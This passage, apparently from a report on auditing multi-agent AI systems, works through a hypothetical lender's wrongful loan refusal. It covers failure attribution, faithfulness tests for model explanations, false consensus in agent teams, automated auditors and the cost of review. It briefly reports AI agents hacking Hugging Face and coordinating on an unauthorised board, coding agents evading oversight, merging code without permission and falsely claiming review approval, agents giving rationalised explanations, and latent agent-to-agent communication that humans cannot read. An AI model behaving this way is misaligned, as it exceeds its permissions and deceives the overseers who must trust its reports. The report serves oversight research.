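Every benchmark here has one correct answer per failure, but real failures may have more than one. Wang and colleagues describe a run from Who&When in which a team of agents had to find a missing character in a short program. One agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked, and a third agent made up a solution. The method estimated that correcting either of the first two steps would have helped without fully solving the problem, and that correcting the third would have helped most, so it named the third agent. This choice stretches the definition of a decisive error and hides two mistakes that a developer should also fix.

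Reid and colleagues describe diffuse causation, in which harm arises from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. Better records cannot solve this problem, and the harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. Experts may have good reason to disagree about such cases, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps its annotators' differing answers instead of requiring them to agree on one.

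Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to describe shared causes with numbers. An agent's degree of responsibility for a result is

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that agent alone. If the agent is not a cause at all, its degree is 0.

Suppose five agents vote on a loan, the majority decides, and all five vote to refuse. No agent could have changed the result alone. If two of the others had voted to approve, the vote would have been 3 to 2, and any remaining vote to refuse would have been decisive. N is therefore 2, and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

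| Vote for refusal | Other votes that must change first | Degree of each agent that voted for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 |

Agents that voted for approval have degree 0. In a 3 to 2 vote the degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole, and the lender could not use them to divide a bill for compensation. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

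The result depends on an accurate model of how the agents influence one another. If the other four agents had copied the first, changing the first vote would have changed all five, and the first agent's degree would be 1 even at 5 to 0. Unequal votes also affect the result. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which a voter with more votes has degree 1 and another has degree 1/2.

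### Causing a failure and answering for it

A high degree of responsibility does not imply a fault. Suppose the lender's orchestrator needed two assessors to advise refusal before refusing a loan. The affordability assessor would then have degree 1, because the applicant would have got the loan if that assessor alone had decided differently. But the assessor correctly divided the figure it received and applied the right limit.

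Chockler and Halpern partly address this with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which accounts for what someone knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, while each has degree of blame 1/10. An agent's input context shows what information it had. The document reader had the tax papers, while the affordability assessor had only the summary.

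Chockler and Halpern's measures do not determine legal responsibility, because they deliberately leave out intentions and the other options available. Chockler and Halpern also point out that a legal argument may depend on what a doctor should have known about a drug, not on what the doctor did know. Reid and colleagues distinguish which agent caused an outcome from who authorised the action. The delegation chain shows who authorised it. The document reader caused the refusal, but the lender owes the applicant an answer whichever agent was at fault, including the vendor's.

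The most legally important act may be missing from the trace. If a manager had waived testing of the document reader's new model, a court might find that decision more serious than anything the agents did. An attribution tool that uses only the trace of the refusal could not identify it.

### What an investigator can do with the answer

An investigator can use automated attribution to decide where to look first. It is best to request several suspected steps, then open each one and compare what the agent read with what it wrote. At the accuracy measured on TraceElephant, a single answer would identify the right step in about three cases out of ten, so the investigator should also check earlier steps, particularly when the tool picks a late one.

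Attributions can also reveal patterns across many failures. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent their methods most often identified as the cause of Magentic-One's failures was also the one most often at fault, although many individual answers were wrong. If a tool attributed 60 of 100 upheld complaints to the document reader, the lender would have good reason to test that agent next. The count would be less reliable for comparing agents that act early with those that act late, because tools miss early mistakes more often.

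The investigator should not report a tool's answer as the established cause, or use it alone to discipline the officer, blame the vendor or divide damages. Wang and colleagues say their method should assist human analysis, not replace it, and is not a mechanism for deciding accountability. The lender also should not let a tool rewrite an agent's instructions automatically because, by TraceElephant's figures, about a third of the changes would go to the wrong agent.

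None of these methods would have flagged the refusal, because they start from a run already known to have failed, and the lender's system recorded this one as a success. The applicant has to complain first, and her tax papers give the investigator the correct income to check the trace against. The investigator can then report what was compared, which definition of the cause applies, and how often the result changed in re-runs with and without the correction.

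## Checking whether stated reasons and agreement are real

The investigator can check the document reader's summary against the tax papers without asking any agent for its reasons. But the lender's records also include the affordability assessor's explanation for advising refusal and the orchestrator's report that two of three assessors agree. A log can record both statements accurately even if neither describes what happened, so the lender has to test them.

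### Plausible and faithful explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people or resemble the reasons a person would give, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually reached its decision.

The affordability assessor explained that rent and repayment would take too much of a monthly income of 2,250 euros. This explanation was faithful, because the assessor did apply the lender's limit to that figure, but the figure was wrong. A faithful explanation does not make a decision correct, but it helps the reader find the mistake.

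Suppose the vendor's agent attributes its "borderline" rating to a late phone bill, but it would have given the same rating without the late bill and a better one if the summary had stated the right income. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The applicant could prove that she paid the bill on time and still get the same rating.

A language model asked for reasons can easily produce a merely plausible explanation, which would not meet the Court of Justice's standard. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) asked older models to explain a separate agent's actions, using a prompt that presumed the actions were right. When the actions were wrong, the models usually still gave fluent justifications for them.

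### Changing a fact to test an explanation

If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model would do in a similar case. The lender already uses prediction to test whether people understand its letters. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use it to test the explanations themselves, with language models as the readers:

1. The model under test reads a short profile, such as a heart patient's, answers a yes-or-no question about it, and explains the answer.
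2. The researchers pick another real profile from the same data that differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and predicts the answer for the new profile, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model under test answers the question for the new profile, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

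gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If a predictor is right 80 times in 100 without explanations and 86 times with them, it has gained 6 of a possible 20, or 30 per cent. A negative score means that the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of profiles. The questions covered health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models served as predictors, and every tested model's explanations improved their predictions. The gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or between 4 and 11 more correct predictions per hundred.

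An explanation was badly misleading if all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading it. This was true in about 7 per cent of cases with leading models and 15.1 per cent with the smallest one. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. If the 7 per cent rate carried over to the lender, about 70 of its 1,000 refusals a month would come with a badly misleading reason.

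About nine-tenths of the gain comes from reasoning that another capable model could supply, rather than from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent for the Claude models, and by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points across the five model families. The result supports the modest conclusion that models usually give sensible criteria and usually follow them.

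The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas, so the lender would have to test its agents on loan applications. In the task closest to lending, predicting a person's income, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed than when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that this was mostly because the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than because of a hidden social bias. Buying a larger model may not help, because faithfulness rose with size among the small open models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones.

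The lender can run this test on the affordability assessor by changing the income in its input to 3,000 euros a month. The assessor should then advise approval, as its explanation implies. The same test on the vendor's agent would show that its explanation about the phone bill is false.

### Whether these tests can work

Herrewijnen and colleagues consider existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for language models' explanations of their own answers. Many of these tests remove the words an explanation names and check whether the answer changes. But the answer may change by chance or because the wording was altered, since even a missing comma can change a model's output. The model may also rely on what it learned in training, as some models still label a text positive or negative after testers remove every word that expresses a feeling.

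Mayne and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They used real profiles instead of damaged text, measured how well predictors do without the explanation, and got similar results with different prompts. They also estimated the effect of chance for two models by collecting many answers to each question. One of them, Qwen3-32B, scored 35.6 per cent, while a perfect predictor could have reached 77.8 per cent despite the model's inconsistency, so chance explains only part of the shortfall. But their main results still rely on one answer per profile.

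The experiment with swapped explanations is evidence against the more basic objection that models lack any access to the process that produces their answers and so have nothing to report. Models' own explanations did better than outsiders' in all five families, including Gemma 3, whose models do not write out separate reasoning before they answer. But the advantage was small, so relying on a model's insight into itself would be unwise.

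Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as an argument to check instead of a report on the model's workings. This is good advice for the lender's officer, who can check "Her income is too low" against the tax papers whether or not it describes what happened inside the agent. But the applicant may be entitled to know how the system reached its decision, and a sound argument for refusing her would not tell her that.

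### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write their reasoning before they answer. This order does not prove that the reasoning determined the answer, although it looks more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. Researchers used to test this by planting a cue that pushed a model towards a particular answer, then checking whether its written reasoning mentioned the cue. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models follow such cues less often, which leaves the test with little to measure. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company says it lacks "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

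Mayne and colleagues also ran their own test on written reasoning instead of the explanations intended for users, and reached the same conclusion. The reasoning helped predictors, but imperfectly. Setting models to reason harder helped only a little more. None of these models had an obvious incentive to mislead, and the researchers leave open whether the results would hold for a model that did.

Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that an institution must explain a decision with a record of the reasoning as it occurred, not a summary written later. Saving the reasoning at the time protects it against convenient rewriting. But a model can write an unfaithful reason before or after a decision, so the lender has to test both the saved reasoning and any later explanation.

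### Comparing reasons with recorded actions

A test that takes less computation is to compare an agent's stated reasons with the log. If the fraud assessor writes that it checked the bank statements, but neither the statements nor extracts from them ever entered its input context, its explanation is false. Ordinary software can check this without rerunning anything.

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding version in which language models played Texas Hold'em poker against one another and against programs with fixed strategies. Before playing each move, an agent had to commit to it and state its reasons in a fixed form that referred to facts of the game, such as the cost of staying in compared with the possible winnings. A program with fixed rules and a language model then checked the reasons against the move and the facts, and classed each explanation as faithful,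 rationalised or uncertain.

In the opening stage, when players have seen only their own cards, most explanations were faithful. Rationalised explanations became much more common once shared cards were on the table, and their share stayed about the same through the three remaining stages. An agent that explains simple applications faithfully may therefore not do so for complicated ones, so the lender should include hard cases in its tests, such as applicants with several sources of income.

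"Rationalised" is a broader category than "unfaithful", though, because it includes explanations that contradict the facts of the game or leave out an important belief. An agent that miscalculated its chances and really did act on the wrong number would fail the check. The affordability assessor's explanation was faithful, but it would also fail if someone compared its 2,250 euros with the tax papers. Comparing explanations with the record works well for finding false statements, but only changing a fact can show what drove the decision.

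Wang and colleagues did that too, with agents that kept numerical ratings of each opponent's style. They altered one rating at a time and kept the rest of the situation the same. The agents' moves changed in 26 to 27 per cent of cases, and the changes went in the expected direction 88 to 89 per cent of the time. The recorded beliefs therefore influenced the agents' play. The lender could similarly remove a note such as "documents look inconsistent" and rerun the agents that read it.

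### Agreement without separate checks

When the orchestrator wrote that two of three assessors advised refusal, it gave the officer a reason to trust the result. Agreement deserves trust only if the agents could have made different mistakes. Suppose each of three assessors is wrong in one case out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong in one case out of a thousand. If two of them copy the third, all three will be wrong in one case out of ten, and their unanimous vote will be no more reliable than one assessor's judgment.

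False consensus is agreement that comes from copying or deference. An agent may adopt a colleague's view during a discussion, or a decision-maker may side with whichever agent has the most impressive title. The lender's assessors did neither, but two of them relied on the same false summary, so their agreement was no better as evidence than if one had copied the other.

### What MedAgentAudit found in medical teams

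*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured such failures in teams of agents that answer medical questions. The rates below come from the current, considerably expanded version, which covers six published team designs. In some, a central agent combines the specialists' opinions. In others, agents debate until a supervisor sees agreement, or they vote, with confident answers counting for more. The questions came from three text collections, including medical licensing exams, and three collections of pathology and radiology images.

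Gu and colleagues collected 3,600 logs of the teams' discussions to find out what can go wrong. A language model labelled the failures in 720 of them, and two clinical experts merged its labels into ten types. Two experts then independently labelled 360 other logs, and the ten types covered every failure they found. Their agreement averaged 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

The researchers then ran 14,400 new cases, in which each of the six designs answered 100 questions from each of the six collections with each of four models. All agents in a team used the same model. As a team worked, an automated auditor based on Gemini 3 Flash examined predetermined steps and marked each type of failure as present or absent.

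| Failure | What happened | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | An agent restated an initial view without adding or correcting anything | 98.42% of 9,815 |
| Authority bias | The decision-maker relied on an agent's role, or on long and technical wording, instead of checking the facts | 28.76% of 10,056 |
| Unresolved conflict | Agents left incompatible claims about the same fact standing | 9.33% of 9,815 |
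| Suppressed correct minority | An incorrect majority overrode agents who were right | 5.11% of 10,056 |

The totals are below 14,400 because some designs lack the relevant step. For example, one sends easy questions to a single agent, and another only counts votes, so it has no reasoning about the decision to examine.

The repetition rate sounds worse than it is, because one repeated view is enough to count a whole case and repeating a correct view does no harm in itself. Counted by step, the rate was 86.89 per cent. Still, it suggests that later rounds of discussion rarely brought new evidence, so agreement in the third round should not count for more than agreement in the first. The teams' accuracy is consistent with this. Pooled across all collections and models, a single model answered 73.7 per cent of the questions correctly, while the six team designs scored between 70.2 and 74.3 per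 cent.

Authority bias depended heavily on the design and the model. The auditor flagged it in 10.6 per cent of cases with one design and 49.4 per cent with another. On text questions, the rate was 2.7 per cent for teams using Gemini 3 Flash and 34.0 per cent for those using a small Qwen model. The lender would have to measure the rate in its own team, since published rates are unlikely to apply.

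The 5.11 per cent rate for suppressed minorities is a share of all audited cases, including those in which no agent disagreed or the majority was right. The rate must have been higher among cases where a correct minority faced an incorrect majority.

Agents can also agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. Two agents may give the same diagnosis but locate the disease in different places, and the decision-maker may notice only that the diagnoses match. The auditor found that decision-makers had overlooked contradictory reasoning at 4.7 per cent of the steps where an agent combined opinions or made a decision.

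### An outdated figure for suppressed minorities

Some later work gives a much higher rate for suppressed minorities. Seck, for example, cites Gu and colleagues for a rate of 24 to 38 per cent "across datasets". These figures are the lowest and highest averages among the six team designs in the earlier version of *MedAgentAudit*. Results for individual datasets varied far more, up to 83 per cent.

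The figure in the earlier version probably does not measure suppression. That version sorted cases into four patterns, all of which assume that the agents disagreed at first. For five of the six designs, the shares of the four patterns add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for cases where all the agents agreed from the start. Yet the same version reports that all the agents were right from the start in 68.6 per cent of successful cases.

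The supposed suppression rate also closely follows the error rate. With the MedAgents design, 78 per cent of answers to the hardest text questions were wrong, and the earlier version counted 79 per cent of cases as suppressed minorities. On licensing exams, the figures were 12 and 11 per cent. The method seems to have counted most wrong answers as suppressed minorities, even when no agent had been right. When two people labelled failures by hand for the same version, suppression made up only 5.9 per cent of what they found.

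The 5.11 per cent in the current version is therefore the better figure, but it comes from an automated auditor that makes mistakes.

### How far to trust the automated auditor

Gu and colleagues had six clinical experts check 400 of the auditor's decisions. For each of the ten types of failure, the researchers selected 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not. Three experts reviewed each step without knowing the auditor's answer, and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

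| Auditor's decision | Experts found the failure | Experts did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (200 steps) | 152 | 48 |
| Not flagged (200 steps) | 6 | 194 |

The experts upheld 76 per cent of the flags and found a failure in 3 per cent of the unflagged steps. Gu and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 96.5 per cent, so the auditor caught nearly all the failures the experts recognised. But that figure applies to a sample in which half the steps had flags. In ordinary use, most failures are rare, so if the auditor misses failures in even a small share of the many unflagged steps, it can miss more than it catches.

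A calculation illustrates the difference. It is not a result from Gu and colleagues. If f is the share of cases with a flag, p the share of flags that are right, and m the share of unflagged cases with a missed failure, the auditor catches

f·p / (f·p + (1 − f)·m)

of all failures. Take 10,000 cases and the flag rate for suppressed minorities, 5.11 per cent. The auditor flags 511 cases, of which 76 per cent, or 388, are real. It leaves 9,489 unflagged, and 3 per cent of those, or 285, contain a failure it missed. It has caught 388 of 673 failures, or about 58 per cent.

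However, the 76 and 3 per cent are averages over all ten types of failure, and the results for suppressed minorities alone are different. The experts upheld 14 of the 20 flags and found no suppressed minorities in the 20 unflagged steps. Taken at face value, this means the auditor caught every suppressed minority, and the true rate was about 3.6 per cent instead of 5.11. These results do not confirm the 58 per cent, but 20 steps are too few to rule it out. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, finding none in 20 steps is compatible with suppressed minorities in up to 14 per cent of unflagged steps. The auditor would then catch only about a fifth of all suppressed minorities.

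The auditor could therefore be anything from excellent to poor. Experts could narrow the range by checking about 600 randomly chosen unflagged cases. If they found no suppressed minority in any of them, then probably fewer than 0.5 per cent of unflagged cases contain one, and the auditor catches at least 88 per cent of all cases that do. The experts would need to check whole cases, because the 5.11 per cent figure is a share of cases, while the validation covered only single steps.

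For authority bias, the experts upheld 13 of 20 flags and again found no misses. This suggests that the true rate is closer to 19 per cent than to 28.76 per cent.

The experts' judgements are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was about 0.50 for suppressed minorities, 0.48 for authority bias and 0.41 for overlooked contradictions. The auditor ran on Gemini 3 Flash, as did a quarter of the teams, and those teams had the lowest rates of suppressed minorities. They may have handled dissent better, or the auditor may have missed more cases in text like its own.

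Wang and colleagues found that the reliability of automated auditors depends on what they are asked to judge. Six models judged whether a poker agent had overestimated or underestimated its opponents, and they were right 95 to 99.9 per cent of the time. When they scored how well the agent's beliefs matched the opponents' behaviour, the correlation between their scores and the measured result ranged from 0.12 to 0.72. The auditors also became less reliable at checking explanations after the opening stage of the game, which is when the players' explanations became less faithful.

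The lender should therefore ask an automated auditor narrow questions, such as "Does the summary state how many months the income covers?", rather than ask it to rate the quality of a decision from 1 to 10. The lender should also have people check a random sample of unflagged cases each month, since checking only flagged cases would never reveal what the auditor misses.

### Changes to the lender's team

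Gu and colleagues measured group failures but did not test remedies. The following changes address the causes of those failures, and the lender should test whether they work.

Each assessor should form its first opinion from the applicant's original papers, and software should save that opinion before the assessor sees anyone else's. Using different models for the assessors would also help, because agents that share a model are likely to miss the same things.

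The orchestrator should count sources as well as votes. Software can trace each finding that supports refusal back through the provenance graph. If two findings depend on the same summary, the officer should see "two findings, both based on the document reader's summary" instead of "two of three assessors", because the two amount to one finding until someone has checked that summary.

If the assessors discuss the case afterwards, the lender should keep their first and revised opinions and everything they read in between. An assessor that changes its opinion after reading the tax papers may have learned something, but if it read only that the others disagree, it has probably deferred to them. The lender can test this by rerunning the assessor with the others' evidence but not their conclusions. Seck proposes a similar safeguard, a separate step that checks whether a challenge exposed a real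 weakness in the reasoning or only applied pressure. Seck tried the whole system on 11 cases, too few to show whether this step helps.

Ordinary software should copy any dissent and its reasons word for word into the decision record, so that the orchestrator cannot drop them from a summary. The record is also useful after the decision. If the vendor's agent had disagreed with 50 refusals and reviewers had overturned 30 of them, the lender would know that it was ignoring a good source.

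Before a refusal goes out, a second agent that has not seen the summary should read the decisive figures from the tax papers. For this applicant, it might return "27,000 for nine months", and software could hold the letter because the two readings differ. But the second agent might make the same mistake as the first, especially if both use the same model, so the officer still needs to see the papers.

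The lender can measure how well this works by planting errors. It could take 100 test applications, put a wrong income into each summary, and count how many errors the team catches. It should also count how many assessors repeat each wrong figure. The lender doesn't need an automated auditor for this test because it knows the right answers in advance.

Finally, the lender must never file an agent's account of an event as the record of that event, and should store the two in separate fields. The refusal letter should draw on the recorded figures, the lender's written rules and the results of re-runs. It should not rely on the decision writer's explanation of the refusal, because that agent never saw the applicant's tax papers but would still give a fluent answer.

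## Choosing how much to record and review as agents multiply

Separate opinions, second readings and monthly samples give the lender more to store and read. It can manage this at 1,000 refusals a month. But suppose it grows to 10,000 applications a day and gives its six agents more to do, so that each takes about 40 steps per application. It then has to decide which safeguards every case needs and which it can apply to only a few.

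### Four costs that grow at different rates

Transparency costs the lender time, storage, human attention, and some freedom in how it lets the agents work.

The delay from checks and approvals depends on the longest chain of steps that wait for one another. Three assessors go through their checks in parallel, so a fourth adds almost no delay. Software takes milliseconds to check and sign a tool call, while a person's approval can take hours, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for people to approve.

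Storage grows with the number of steps and the amount of text the lender keeps for each. Reviewers have more to read as the amount of new text grows, and they read no faster when the team gets bigger. Restricting the agents, for example by allowing them to exchange only readable text, can also make their work slower or worse. This loss is harder to see because the lender does not observe the work they would have done without the restriction.

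The number of connections between agents can grow faster than the number of agents. In a team of n agents, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could exchange messages. If all messages pass through one agent acting as orchestrator, there are only n − 1 connections.

| Agents | Connections in a star | Possible pairs in an open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 15 |
| 12 | 11 | 66 |
| 80 | 79 | 3,160 |

An unused connection between agents takes up no storage, but to show that the fraud assessor reached its finding independently, an auditor has to rule out every path by which it could have received another agent's finding. An open discussion has far more of these paths. Agents can also create connections that nobody planned. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI agents hacked the AI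 company Hugging Face over several days and coordinated the attack on a shared message board that nobody had authorized.

### How large agent teams are

Reid and colleagues found that teams in customer-facing work are mostly small and usually have only one agent active at a time. Naik and colleagues say their sample of 13 builders was small partly because such systems were still experimental and concentrated in large technology organisations.

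Research tasks can involve far more agents. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, examines one test run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning study and write it up as a paper. The orchestrator made 554 tool calls and started sub-agents 79 times. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, and someone who read only the orchestrator's text would have missed the 89 per cent that were in the sub-agents' work. Reading everything at 240 words a minute would take around 17 working weeks.

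This was a single test run, not a product in use. Pilditch and colleagues add that agents in such tests can work for days or weeks, generate billions of tokens and delegate to hundreds of sub-agents. The lender's team of six agents is large for customer service but tiny for research.

### What it takes to store everything

An agent receives its whole input context again at every step. If the contexts average 20,000 tokens, the lender's agents read

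6 × 40 × 20,000 = 4.8 million tokens

for each decision. A token takes up about four bytes, so saving every context in full would need about 19 megabytes per decision, 192 gigabytes a day and 70 terabytes a year.

Most of this is repetition, because each context consists mostly of text the agent already had at the previous step. If each step adds only 500 new tokens, a decision adds 120,000 in total. Storing those once takes about half a megabyte per decision, or 4.8 gigabytes a day. A year's records would take less than two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

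Software removes the repeats by dividing each context into pieces, such as one message or one tool result, and storing every piece under its hash. The entry for step 12 then needs only a reference to the context of step 11 and the hash of whatever is new. An auditor can still rebuild exactly what the agent read. When a context fills up, many systems shorten it by replacing old messages with a summary. This happened eight times in the run that Pilditch and colleagues studied. After a replacement, the entry has to record which pieces the software removed and what replaced them, or the rebuilt context will contain text the agent no longer had.

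The lender should remove repeats within each application but not across applications, because it encrypts each application with a separate key and must be able to destroy that key on schedule. The agents' standing instructions contain no personal data, so the lender can keep one copy for all applications.

The lender could store even less by keeping only the links between each finding and its evidence. But as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agents' records, different runs can leave the same links, so the lender would know what supported a finding without being able to reconstruct how the agents reached it. With only 4.8 gigabytes of records a day, it has little reason to accept that limitation.

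### What it takes to read it

The 120,000 new tokens for one decision amount to about 90,000 words, which take over six hours to read at 240 words a minute. Reading a single day's decisions would take about 7,800 people eight hours each.

Few reviews need the whole file. A reviewer could check the decisive figures against the tax papers in perhaps five minutes, but would find only mistakes in those figures.

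Because storage is so much cheaper than reading, the lender can afford to record far more than it reviews. It also has to, because it can review a case later but must record it while the agents are deciding, before anyone knows whether it will lead to a complaint. If the lender kept full records for a random 1 per cent of cases, 99 out of 100 complaints would probably concern a case without full records.

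The main objection to recording everything is privacy, not cost, because each extra file is another copy of someone's financial information. Encrypting the files and deleting them after a set time addresses much of this concern. Recording only some cases would mean deciding in advance which applicants will be able to get an answer.

### Choosing which cases to review

Suppose 20 of the day's 10,000 decisions contain a serious mistake and the lender reviews 100 decisions at random. Each mistake has a 99 per cent chance of staying outside the sample, so the chance of seeing at least one is

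1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

If the lender reviews 1 per cent of files, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault only after 299 mistakes, which takes 15 days at this rate. To have the same chance within a single day, it would have to review about 1,400 files. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. If they overlook half, the fault will have harmed 598 applicants before the lender has a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

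Common faults are much easier to find than rare ones. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2 per cent of sessions, an agent seriously evaded oversight, and in about 2 per cent it seriously misrepresented its success. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without permission, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If a fault occurs in 2 per cent of sessions, a random sample of 149 sessions has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case.

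Random selection can pick up faults nobody has thought of, and it lets the lender estimate how often things go wrong overall. The estimate is rough, though. If reviewers find no mistakes in 100 files, as many as 3 per cent of all decisions could still be wrong, or 300 a day.

Selecting applications by risk can find far more mistakes with the same effort. If all 20 mistakes concern the 100 applicants with less than a year of earnings, reviewing those 100 applications would find every mistake, but reviewing 100 others would find none. Useful signs of risk include a recent change of model, a missing field, disagreement among the assessors, and a figure close to a limit.

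The lender can also wait until someone complains before reviewing a case, which is how the wrongful refusal came to light. Spending six hours on each review is then reasonable, because somebody already suspects harm. The Hugging Face investigation was a larger review of this kind. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried it out after the attack.

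| Selection | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | An estimate of the overall error rate, and some chance of finding any kind of fault | Most mistakes of a rare kind |
| By risk | Many mistakes for little effort, if the lender has identified the right group | Faults that nobody expected |
| After a complaint | Cases where someone has noticed possible harm | Refusals that people accept, and loans that the lender should not have granted |

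The lender needs all three. It should not shrink the random sample to make room for risk-based reviews, because cutting the sample from 100 files to 50 lowers the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 mistakes from 18 to about 10 per cent.

### Letting other models read first

A language model can read every file, which people cannot. Transect, software that Pilditch and colleagues built, organises this kind of review. One set of programs extracts recorded facts, such as tool calls and token use, without a model. Another uses one or more models to label what the agents were doing at each stage, with categories the evaluators defined beforehand. Transect puts the facts and labels on one timeline and links each label to the passages behind it.

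The research run's timeline showed that most of the work went into practical operations and writing the manuscript, with little sign of sustained effort to develop hypotheses. A reviewer could hardly have learned this from the finished paper, but could check it on the timeline without reading 13 million tokens.

The computing may be affordable. Assuming a model costs one euro per million tokens read, reading the new text once would cost 12 cents per decision, or 1,200 euros a day. Using three models to judge separately would triple that.

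False alarms take up more of the lender's scarce review time. Suppose the model catches 16 of the day's 20 mistakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound decisions. People then have to review 216 files, of which only about one in 14 contains a mistake. This is still far better than reviewing 216 random files, which would contain less than half a mistake on average. But the lender has to pay for both the reviews and the model, and it will not find the other four mistakes unless it also samples the unflagged files.

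Pilditch and colleagues note that labels can be stable, or match across several models, and still be wrong, so someone has to compare them with an expert's judgement. They also warn that the choice of model, the wording of the categories and the size of the passages can all affect the result. An evaluator who can adjust these settings after seeing the results could arrive at almost any finding, so the lender should fix them beforehand and store them with the labels.

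A label can also describe what a sub-agent was told to do, which may differ from what it did. One of Transect's programs classifies sub-agents by their instructions. At the lender, such a program might label the document reader "extracts annual income" even though it had reported only nine months of earnings. The screening model also reads text that other agents wrote, which could contain instructions aimed at the screening model.

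### Giving the agents less freedom

The lender can also reduce the amount of reviewing by making the agents' work simpler to follow.

With a fixed workflow, software decides which agent runs next and what it receives. An auditor then knows which steps to expect, and a simple program can report a missing one. But the workflow may have no step for an unusual case, such as an applicant who lives on a foreign pension and rent from farmland and may need questions that nobody planned. Loan applications are similar enough that the lender can use a fixed workflow and pass the exceptions to a person. A fixed workflow would limit a team doing open-ended research much more, because the team cannot know at the start which tasks it will need.

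Using fewer agents leaves fewer handoffs to check. If ordinary code did the affordability calculation instead of an agent, each decision would take 40 fewer agent steps and 20,000 fewer new tokens, and the number of possible pairs of agents would fall from 15 to 10.

Merging the document reader with the assessors is a harder choice. A single agent would have the tax papers in its context when it assessed the loan, so the nine months could not be lost in a summary. But the context would be longer, and no other agent would check the evidence separately. In the medical tests by Gu and colleagues, teams did about as well as a single model, so the lender should not assume that extra agents improve its decisions. The lender can plant errors in test applications, run them with and without a particular agent, and keep the agent only if it catches enough errors to justify the extra reading.

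Requiring approval only for irreversible acts saves the most human time. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 applications end in refusal and an officer needs five minutes to compare each refusal with the tax papers. That still takes 250 hours a day, or about 31 full-time officers. If the lender employs only five, they have 48 seconds for each refusal and will end up approving refusals they haven't properly checked.

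Whether a refusal can be reversed depends on how long the mistake lasts. The lender can withdraw the letter the next morning, but six months later the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or given up her business. IMDA's advice to require approval for irreversible actions therefore doesn't clearly settle whether refusals need approval. The lender should keep an officer reviewing every refusal, because a reversible mistake does little harm only if someone notices it in time. It can reduce review elsewhere, for example by letting agents send reminders and requests for missing documents without approval.

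### Agents that exchange internal states

All these methods assume that agents communicate in text. They do not have to. Inside a language model, each step of the computation produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the model normally turns into a token before continuing. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents skip the words. Their method, LatentMAS, works like this:

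1. An agent reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it takes the hidden state from the model's last layer, adjusts it to resemble an ordinary input, and feeds it back into the model. It repeats this up to 80 times without writing anything.
3. Software copies the agent's working memory into the next agent. This memory, known as the key-value cache, holds numbers that every layer has stored about the text and hidden states processed so far.
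4. The next agent continues from there, and only the last agent writes an answer in words.

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, medicine and programming. They used five fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and compared LatentMAS with single models and with teams that wrote messages. LatentMAS used 70.8 to 83.7 per cent fewer output tokens and was 4 to 4.3 times as fast, with accuracy up to 14.6 per cent higher.

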